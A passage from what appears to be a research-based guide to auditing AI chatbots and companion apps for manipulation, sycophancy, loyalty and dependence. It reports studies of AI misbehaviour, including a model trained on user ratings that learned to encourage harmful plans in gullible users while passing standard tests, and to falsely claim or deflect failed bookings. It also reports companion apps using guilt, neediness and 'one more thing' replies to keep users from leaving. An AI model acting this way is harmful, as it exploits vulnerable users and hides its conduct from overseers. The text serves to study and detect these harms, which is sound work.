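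Both may be right if the organisers' conclusion is about static schedules, where a good model helps to search a huge number of possibilities. The winning algorithm was dynamic, so it could react to players in a way the static schedules could not. Its success therefore doesn't show that psychological rules are better in general. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary was also dynamic but used a quantitative model, and it achieved almost exactly the same result with different people. An auditor shouldn't rule out steering just because a company has no sophisticated model of its users, since a simple rule can be enough.

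### Checking the reward log

Suppose an auditor suspects that a product uses such a schedule. In an invented example, a person picks the target 70 times in 100 and collects 22 rewards from it and 3 from the other option. The target produced a reward 31 per cent of the times the person chose it (22 ÷ 70), and the other option 10 per cent (3 ÷ 30). On these figures, the person was sensible to prefer the target.

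The auditor can't tell from the collected rewards whether the other option was worse or the system hid that option's rewards. The player can't tell either, because the game never shows the rewards for the option they passed up. So the operator has to log every reward on offer, including the ones nobody collected.

| | Rewards on offer | On the 70 trials when the person chose the target | On the 30 trials when the person chose the other option |
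|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25 | 22 collected | 3 missed |
| Other option | 25 | 22 missed | 3 collected |

The full log shows that each option had 25 rewards, but most of the other option's rewards were available only when the person was choosing the target. The person chose the target 70% of the time, so if the timing of the rewards had not depended on their choices, they would have collected about 17.5 rewards from the target (25 × 0.7) and 7.5 from the other option (25 × 0.3).

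Some difference from these averages is normal. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce one this large:

1. Subtract the rewards collected from the other option from those collected from the target. Here the gap is 22 − 3 = 19, compared with an expected gap of 10.
2. Keep the person's choices in their original order, but shuffle each option's 25 rewards randomly over the 100 trials.
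3. Work out the gap the person would have had with the shuffled rewards.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the gap is 19 or more.

In this example, about 7 shuffles in 10,000 would produce such a large gap. This makes the record suspicious, but an auditor who checked 10,000 similar users of an honest product would expect to find about seven such records. The calculation assumes that the system placed each option's rewards independently. If it always rewarded both options on the same trials, the auditor should shuffle the two sets together, and the figure would rise to about 180 in 10,000.

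The test can also give a low figure for a fixed schedule, because people react to rewards. If such a schedule happens to reward the target several times in a row, someone who stays with a winning option will collect more of those rewards than the shuffles predict. A low figure therefore shows that rewards and choices coincided unusually often, but not that the system adjusted the rewards to the person's choices.

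An auditor can test whether the reward schedule responds to users' choices by comparing users who are at the same point in the game and have the same number of rewards left on each option. Suppose the other option holds a reward for 45 per cent of users who have just chosen the target five times in a row, but for only 10 per cent of the rest. If there are enough users to rule out chance, the schedule must be responding to their choices. If the auditor can run the program, an even simpler test is to give it two invented histories that differ only in the person's choices and see whether it places the next rewards differently.

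A real schedule may produce a smaller gap than 22 rewards to 3. The averages that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that a typical player facing their winning algorithm collected roughly 19 rewards from the target and 6 from the other option. With 70 target choices, about one shuffle in five would produce a gap at least that large, so one player's log would probably not reveal the schedule. But over 100 players, chance would typically shift the average gap by only about 0.3 rewards, so an excess of two or three would stand out.

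None of these checks would reliably catch a static schedule that exploits what most people do. To catch one, the auditor needs a trial in which a random half of users get the product's normal schedule and the other half get the same number of rewards at random times. If the first group chooses the target more often, the timing is steering them, whether or not the schedule adapts to each person.

### From one-cent rewards to praise

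We can't tell from these results how strongly a product could steer choices that matter to people. In the game, nobody has a reason to prefer the left square to the right one, and sticking with the wrong one costs a few cents. As with evaluative conditioning, existing feelings about a real friend could weaken the effect. With more at stake, people might also explore their options more carefully. Neither Dezfouli and colleagues nor the competition tested whether players still preferred the target after the game, so we don't know whether the effect outlasts the 100 choices.

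Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory results may not apply to more complicated settings. They cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice. The average effect of nudges was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, compared with 1.16 for their own algorithm. Those nudges were very different from a reward schedule, but the difference in effect size is a good reason not to apply the 70 per cent figure to everyday life.

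But a product could be more powerful than the game, because a company doesn't have to offer equal rewards for every choice and can keep adjusting its schedule for months. If it simply rewards one choice more often, the auditor can detect this by counting the rewards for each choice, without a permutation test.

Chatbots rarely pay their users, but they can reward them with praise. People plausibly repeat whatever brings them praise or warmth, but the available evidence is less direct. For example, *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that constant praise could lead users to seek affirmation from a chatbot and become unhealthily attached to it, but does not test this.

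*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions, and rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher.

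This comparison has no neutral group, so the difference may arise because people liked the agreement, disliked the criticism, or both. The researchers also asked people about their intentions after a single conversation and did not observe whether they came back. Even if they had, a return to the chatbot would not show that someone repeated the particular remark it praised.

In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read a reply from an AI system. The researchers varied whether the reply agreed with them and whether its tone was friendly or machine-like. The friendly tone did not change how right people thought they were. Agreement made people more eager to use the system again, but less so when the tone was friendly, though that difference was only just statistically significant. Warmth and agreement may therefore have different effects, and an auditor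 should vary them separately.

A direct test could use a harmless choice. Participants repeatedly choose whether a chatbot's next quiz question will be about rivers or planets. For a random half of them, the chatbot replies warmly when they choose rivers and neutrally when they choose planets. Each person in the other half is paired with someone in the first and gets warm replies at the same points as their partner, whatever they choose. Both groups get the same amount of warmth, so if the first group chooses rivers more often, the link between the choice and the warmth is responsible. The researchers can then make all the replies neutral and see how long the preference lasts.

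If warmth does act as a reward, an auditor could examine a companion app's logs much as they would the game's. To check whether Ines's app rewards criticism of Tom, the auditor would mark each message in which she criticises him and rate the warmth of the reply. But the app never produced the replies it would have given to different messages, so the logs contain no uncollected rewards. To get those replies, the auditor would have to give the same version of the app altered copies of the conversation, for instance with her criticism replaced by a neutral remark.

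### When users' approval trains the model

Users can also steer a model with rewards, because the company can train it on their thumbs-up ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if some users reward harmful replies.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, and then collected new conversations.

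In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made some of these users gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and those users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they had written about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans but still gave the other users appropriate advice.

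Unlike Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, the model had no instruction to steer anyone. It targeted susceptible users because this produced the highest total rating.

Targeting a small group makes the problem easy to miss. If 2 per cent of conversations involve a susceptible user, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36 per cent chance of including no such user (0.98 to the power of 50). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2 per cent of users. An auditor therefore has to include users with different vulnerabilities in the tests and report results for each group, because an overall average could look normal.

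The researchers tried remedies with mixed results. Adding conventional safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking system failed. Instead of learning to claim that it had made the booking, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to recognise as a problem.

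All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The results therefore show that this type of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour when they trained other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these were much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

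A few months later, a related problem appeared in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

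OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes combined to cause the problem. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. This is the company's own account, and OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed.

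Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. A trial that mainly measures approval is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because sycophancy is behaviour aimed too much at winning approval.

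The incident supports Williams and colleagues' concern about training on user feedback, but OpenAI does not mention any targeting of susceptible users in its account. The change was noticeable enough for the company to identify it within days. If the model had flattered only 2 per cent of users, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

ChatGPT and its competitors were still sycophantic after the update was withdrawn. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025 on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. For the experiment with written disputes, the researchers took their agreeable replies from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predated the update by five months.

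Users may not recognise this behaviour as flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people with an agreeable chatbot described it as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as people whose chatbot disagreed with them.

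## Measuring loyalty to an AI system and dependence on it

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot took their side were more willing to use it again. People also return to a good dentist, so willingness to return isn't enough to show loyalty. An auditor can observe loyalty only when people keep using a system despite some disadvantage to themselves. To measure dependence, the auditor has to examine what happens when people try to cut down and what their use displaces.

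### Loyalty to the system, the company or a third party

Suppose Ines pays £15 a month for her companion app. A rival charges £5, does as well in blind comparisons and can import her old conversations. If she stays, she may be loyal to the character she talks to or to the company that runs it. She may also be loyal to neither and stay only because she doesn't want to spend an evening moving her account.

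A user loyal to the AI system turns down better alternatives, is distressed when the company changes or withdraws the system, and would follow it to another company if they could. A user loyal to the company keeps paying after it replaces the system, and defends the company when, say, a newspaper reports that it leaked users' messages.

People can also become loyal to someone the system favours, such as an advertiser or a political party. If Ines's app often recommends one insurer, she may renew a policy that costs £80 more than an identical one. This loyalty is the easiest to overlook because it can continue after she deletes the app, and she may think of it as her own opinion of the insurer.

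### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A goodbye is useful to an auditor because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for 60 common parting phrases. At least one phrase appeared in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 with Flourish, a well-being app. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than 50 per cent of the longest did.

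The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they rarely disagreed. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes (37.4 per cent). The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai.

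Flourish gave no manipulative replies. However, an app that replies manipulatively to 1.5 per cent of goodbyes would also show none in a test of 200 about one time in 20 (0.985 to the power of 200), so an auditor who wants to rule out rare manipulation needs a larger sample.

The audit tested real apps with simulated users who had no history on them, so long-standing users may see more or fewer of these replies. It also can't show whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else, a question De Freitas and colleagues leave open. Character.ai, for example, offers millions of characters that its users created, and some of those users may have wanted a clingy one.

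The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then picked a ready-made goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages for each reply. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

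| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("one more thing") | 15.5% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
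| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, appeared in 3.2 per cent of the manipulative replies, but the researchers did not test it. The audit percentages add up to more than 100, so some replies must have combined tactics.

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline claim, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages after the "one more thing" reply. That reply added about 80 seconds to the time people spent in the chat.

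Curiosity explained much of its effect. People who received it were more curious about what the chatbot would write next, and more curious people stayed longer. With all five tactics, anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer, which fits the idea that angry people sent a quick rebuke and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people rated their feelings only after the chat ended and were not randomly assigned to feel curious or angry.

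The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it. After the chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, that person suggested talking again after eight that evening.

These extra messages are evidence that the tactics work, but not that anyone had become loyal, since participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to rely on a bond. Some tactics may even reduce loyalty, since people were much more inclined to abandon an app that restrained them or claimed to need them. The reply that kept people in the conversation longest had no clear effect on their intention to abandon the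 app, though they recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral one. An auditor who looks only at complaints and cancellations could therefore miss the most effective tactic.

Needy replies might have more effect on long-term users. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) suggests that such replies exploit people's desire to look after someone in distress, so that leaving means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. The experiment with Jessie offers little support for this, since guilt explained none of the effects. But De Freitas predicts that the tactics will have more effect when people are more attached. Researchers could test this by first randomly assigning people to a more or less personal relationship with the chatbot.

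### Grief when a model changes

Users' reactions to losing a familiar chatbot can reveal a bond that a single goodbye doesn't. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. In a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, De Freitas and three colleagues studied both events using 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. They compared the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after it, according to Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

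The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Roughly 20 per cent of Replika posts about losing an attachment, and 15 per cent of such ChatGPT posts, also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers had only the wording of the posts, so they could not tell whether the writers were ill.

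These percentages describe posts rather than people. Suppose a forum normally gets 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If its regular members post as usual and people who normally stay silent add 400 negative posts, the negative share rises from 13 to 38 per cent (530 ÷ 1,400). So some of the increase could come from a change in who was posting. People also write for an audience, and *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of what users discuss in companion forums, cautions that describing a relationship in public is a social act and doesn't clearly show private experience.

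The team's surveys suggest that the reaction was more than ordinary annoyance. According to De Freitas's summary, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology they were asked about, but not to be noticeably more disappointed by it. They expected to mourn only a pet more. The users were predicting their reactions to a loss that had not happened, but their answers suggest that they distinguish losing a companion from losing a convenient product.

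OpenAI restored GPT-4o after thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, but later scheduled its permanent shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The day after the scheduled shutdown, The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) described users as angry and grieving. Many belonged to online groups such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had 48,000 members. They found the newer models less emotional, and most dismissed criticism of relationships with chatbots as a moral panic.

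Many of these people were defending a model against the company that made it, so people can be loyal to a system without being loyal to its maker. But not everyone who objected was grieving. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* found that many critics of the August 2025 change complained that GPT-5 performed worse or that they could no longer choose their model, so an auditor who counts every protest as attachment would overstate how attached users were.

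The groups are also small compared with ChatGPT's total audience. Their 48,000 members equal about one in 10,000 of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in spring 2025. Many attached users will never have joined a group, so this fraction doesn't measure how common attachment is, but it shows that the most visible users may be far from typical.

### Why grief doesn't prove that anyone engineered the loyalty

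Grief shows that people valued what they lost, but not how they came to value it. Replika users expected to mourn a pet even more than their AI companion, although pets are not designed to retain subscribers. A chatbot that listened patiently during a divorce could be hard to lose even if it had never used manipulative tactics.

The users may also have differed from other people from the start. De Freitas told Boles that he suspects the reaction comes partly from the users, who may for instance have fewer friends offline, and partly from how companies design the apps, but he doesn't know how much comes from each.

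*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for mental health support or becoming attached to a model, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Something about the model may have encouraged this, but a new release also attracts new users and publicity, which could explain the rise. The number of posts also can't show what OpenAI intended.

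A randomised trial could test whether a tactic increases attachment to an app. One group would use the app with the tactic and the other without it, then both would take the same short break from it. If the first group missed the app more, although both had found it equally helpful, the tactic would be a likely cause.

The absence of grief proves little too. Someone who has never been without a chatbot has had no occasion to miss it.

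### Trials of companionship and dependence

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the larger trials relevant to this question. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that they assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days and that the same project surveyed about 4,000 users.

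Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade* reports the best-known finding, that heavy use for emotional support and companionship was correlated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socialising. People often mistake this correlation for a result of the random assignment. The researchers assigned the version of the chatbot, but the heavy users chose to use it more and may already have been lonelier.

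De Freitas also points out that the two studies he considers strongest on whether AI companions replace human contact both lacked a group that used no AI. One was a four-week randomised trial, and the other questioned the same people repeatedly over 12 months.

Trials with other comparisons have found benefits. In experiments by De Freitas and another team, talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up between sessions. In a six-week study, college students with a well-being companion reported better well-being, less loneliness and a closer connection to their university than students without it. The comparison group was given no alternative, so some of the improvement could have come from taking part in a programme that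 the students expected to help.

In another trial that De Freitas describes, people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot. But the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison somewhat favored the human peers.

These results could both be true. Ines could feel less lonely after each evening with the app and still ring her sister less often. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports a study that associated AI companions with both effects. A trial that measured only mood would miss any loss of contact with other people.

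Evidence about dependence comes mostly from surveys. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises a survey of 123 Replika users, in which people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups for companion chatbots, which probably attract unusually committed users. They asked only about relationships that already existed, so the survey can't show whether the high ratings or the dependence came first.

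### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether even the strongest cases meet psychologists' definitions of attachment or addiction. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies and concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*).

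The review used strict definitions. A bond counts as attachment only if it combines closeness, distress at separation, a safe haven and a secure base. Use counts as problematic only if a person loses control over it, lets it displace other priorities, or continues despite real harm. Asking a chatbot for reassurance every night isn't problematic use unless it also meets one of those three criteria.

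The review is limited because its 12 studies cover systems ranging from remote-controlled robots to modern chatbots, and two of the studies had not been peer reviewed. The team no longer had its original search records, so it rechecked the studies it had and does not claim to have found every relevant one. The team concludes that the case is unproven, but better studies could still prove it.

De Freitas argues that all four signs of attachment already appear among users of AI companions. Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. But his evidence for different signs comes from different people. The evidence for staying close includes interviews with 14 Replika users, the evidence for distress at separation comes largely from Reddit posts, and some of the evidence for a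 secure base comes from a survey of teenagers. He concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. Researchers would make a stronger case if they followed one group of users for months and found all four signs in the same people.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the main evidence on the other side of the addiction question. The researchers presented it at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers, too late for a review that stopped at 2025. They searched 14 Reddit forums for terms such as "addiction" and "hooked", and analysed 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use of a chatbot. The most common pattern was immersion in fictional worlds (125 entries), followed by emotional attachment to a companion (86) and compulsive searching for information (13). The researchers think all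 three depend on the "AI Genie" effect, the ability to get exactly what one wants with very little effort.

People described specific symptoms in 197 of the 334 entries. In 55 per cent of these, they wrote that the chatbot dominated their thoughts or behaviour, in 32 per cent that it interfered with other parts of their lives, in 23 per cent that they had tried and failed to cut down, and in 19 per cent that they felt bad without it. The first symptom is weak evidence of addiction, since people who have just fallen in love or taken up chess may also think of little else. Interference and failed attempts to cut down are much closer to what the strict definition requires. People described interference in 63 entries, or 19 per cent of the full 334.

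Shen and colleagues respond to critics who had found too little evidence of real harm, and the Reddit posts they studied do contain some. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and reported physical chest pain when doing anything else. But Cohen, in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, points out that no clinician assessed anyone, that all the material came from Reddit, and that the team read only the top three comments on each post. The team also looked specifically for people who described themselves as addicted, so their numbers can't measure how common the problem is.

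Some people report serious trouble with chatbots, but researchers have yet to show that this trouble is a distinct disorder. Clinicians need to know whether it is because the answer affects diagnosis and treatment, but an auditor can measure loyalty and dependence without settling the question. A person can be loyal to a system or dependent on it, as those terms are used here, without being attached or addicted.

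### A measurement plan

An auditor could recruit people who are about to start using a companion app, assign them at random to the ordinary app, a version without the suspected tactics, or no companion app, and follow them for six months. The auditor should start measuring before the first conversation and continue throughout. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that many users of general chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support within days, while unhealthy attachments can develop gradually.

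A chatbot app's logs record when people talk to it, for how long and about what, which is useful context but does not measure dependence. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who use a chatbot equally often may be enjoying themselves, seeking occasional reassurance or relying on it to manage their emotions. Questionnaires can help distinguish these uses. Research@SMU (2026) describes an AI Attachment Scale, developed in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, and a separate scale for dependency. Using both reduces the risk of mistaking affection for loss of control.

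**Attempted exits.** The logs can also show how often people keep talking after a goodbye, abandon a cancellation halfway, or reinstall the app after deleting it. Because most conversations contain no goodbye, the auditor should also ask people each week how much they intend to use the app. Someone who plans 60 minutes and spends 95 overruns by 58 per cent. One such week means little. But if overruns keep growing with the ordinary app and not with the version that lets people leave, the tactics are probably making it harder to stop. Failed attempts to quit matter most. In Shen and colleagues' material, 15 of the 28 entries that rated an attempt to cut down or stop described it as unhelpful.

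**A planned break.** After three months, a random half of each app group stops using the app for a week, while the other half keeps using it. Everyone rates their mood and loneliness daily and records how they spend their evenings. The results must include people who return to the app early, because they may be the most dependent. The same people could separately take a week off from a video app, to show how much they miss any familiar routine.

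Distress during the break is not enough to show dependence, since people may also miss a helpful therapist. It is more worrying if someone can't complete the break despite wanting to, or has nobody else to turn to. The auditor must also make sure the break is safe. In one study De Freitas cites, 3 per cent of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. People who rely on the app in a crisis should not take part in this step, and everyone else should have a person they can contact.

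**Willingness to switch.** The auditor can find out what people are loyal to by varying the character and the company separately. In this invented example, the auditor offers 800 users £10 to move for a month, with their conversation history, to another account that performs equally well in blind tests. There are four offers, which combine the same or a different character with the same or a different company. Each offer goes to 200 users at random, and the table shows how many refuse.

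| | Same company | New company |
|---|---|---|
| **Same character** | 30% | 35% |
| **New character** | 70% | 75% |

Thirty per cent of users refuse to move even to a new account with the same character and company, probably because they dislike the inconvenience or distrust the offer. Changing the character raises refusals by an average of 40 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 34 to 46), and changing the company raises them by 5 points (about −1 to 11). The users are therefore mainly attached to the character, with no clear evidence of loyalty to the company.

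A user could reasonably object that the character is what she pays for, so staying serves her interests. The trial shows how much people will give up to stay, but not whether they are wrong to do so. It helps to ask participants at the start what would make them want to leave, such as losing touch with a friend or spending more than £20 a month. If that later happens and they still refuse a good alternative, the case for calling their behaviour loyalty is much stronger.

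Loyalty to a third party needs its own test. For several weeks, the app recommends a particular brand of coffee to a random half of consenting users and never mentions it to the rest. Three months after the last recommendation, everyone chooses between that brand and an equally good one that costs 50p less. If 40 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second pay extra for the recommended brand, the recommendations have produced a lasting preference in about 15 in every 100 people. A company that accepts payment for recommendations should run this test with the product it promotes.

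**Ties with other people.** Before the trial and every month during it, participants record how much time they spend with friends and family, how many people they contact, and whom they would ask for help in an emergency. With their permission, the auditor can ask a friend the same questions, since someone drifting away from others may not notice. The group without a companion app provides the baseline.

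The auditor should then look at these measures together for each person. Someone who talks to the app for three hours a day, completes the break easily and sees friends as often as before is a heavy user but not a dependent one. A person who uses it for only 20 minutes a day may well be dependent if she has tried four times to stop and no longer rings her sister.

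## Searching conversations for manipulation, and checking whether it worked

Trials can show what a product does to people, but they take months, and an auditor first needs to know which tactics to test. Auditors can look for these tactics in the product's conversations. In the study of companion apps' replies to goodbyes, two people could judge all 1,200 replies, but nobody can read the millions of conversations that a popular chatbot may have in a day, so auditors use another language model to search them. The search can find passages that look manipulative, but it can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Studies that have measured both how manipulative the passages look and whether they changed people's minds have found only a weak connection.

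### Using a language model as a judge

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Write a definition of each manipulative cue, with examples of replies that contain it and replies that don't.
2. Give these to a language model, the judge, together with a reply and the conversation that led up to it. Ask whether the reply contains the cue and which words show it.
3. Have people label a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's answers, and compare the two.
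4. If they agree well enough, run the judge on the remaining replies and count the cues.

The judge needs to see the earlier conversation because whether a statement is manipulative can depend on what came before it. For example, "Most of your colleagues have already signed up" is social pressure in a sales pitch, but simply an answer if the user asked how many colleagues had signed up.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a judge to look for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, disparaging or blaming an outside group, making users doubt the people and institutions around them, and making users doubt their own perception. On a set of clear examples, the judge's labels matched those of outside experts 94.8 per cent of the time. The judge found 93.8 per cent of the cues, and 92.8 per cent of the cues it reported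 were correct.

The team also built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives. On this test, the judge agreed with human readers only 57.3 per cent of the time.

The lay readers may have been wrong in some of these cases. When experts labelled a small number of the hard replies, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned something closer to the experts' view. But 0.15 is also close to chance, so nobody knows the right labels for the borderline replies. An auditor should report clear and borderline cases separately, because a company can fairly dispute the borderline ones.

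### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations are manipulative. The judge flags 90 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 per cent of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Manipulative | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
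| **Flagged** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Passed** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct. If the product showed every alarm to users as a warning, about 85 per cent of the warnings would be wrong.

DeepMind's judge did much better than this on the clear examples because manipulative cues were common in them. The published figures imply that roughly 39 per cent of the examples contained the cue and that the judge's specificity was about 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent had contained it, about 17 per cent of the same judge's alarms would have been correct, rather than 93 per cent.

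Specificity may be higher on ordinary conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated chats in which the model helped someone decide without arguing for a side, and the judge flagged 1.9 per cent of its replies. If the false alarm rate in the example above were 2 per cent instead of 5, about 31 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

A search like this is still useful, because people can check 585 conversations much more easily than 10,000. A second language model could do some of the checking, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. The auditor can also correct the overall count. The judge flagged 5.85 per cent of conversations, so the estimated true rate is

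(5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

The raw count would have overstated the problem almost sixfold. But the correction is sensitive to errors. If the false alarm rate were really 5.5 per cent, the estimate would fall to 0.4 per cent.

Auditors also need to specify whether they are counting replies or conversations, because the two rates can be very different. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of replies, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation with 30 replies has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98³⁰).

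### What the benchmarks test

Searching real conversations shows what has already happened. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models before release, testing every model in the same set of situations.

DarkBench (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for manipulative design patterns, including flattery, tactics for keeping users in the conversation, and "sneaking", or slipping something past the user. DarkPatterns-LLM (Asif and colleagues, 2025) has 401 examples and covers several kinds of covert harm, including psychological manipulation and emotional harm. With that many examples, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

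Both benchmarks evaluate single replies, so they are quick to run and easy to repeat. They can catch a model that flatters people straight away, but not one that first wins someone's trust and then exploits it.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with 1,000 scenarios, each leading to a four-turn conversation. The scenarios cover emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic issues and decisions where the rules are unclear. The team tested 13 models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user in all 13,000 conversations. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

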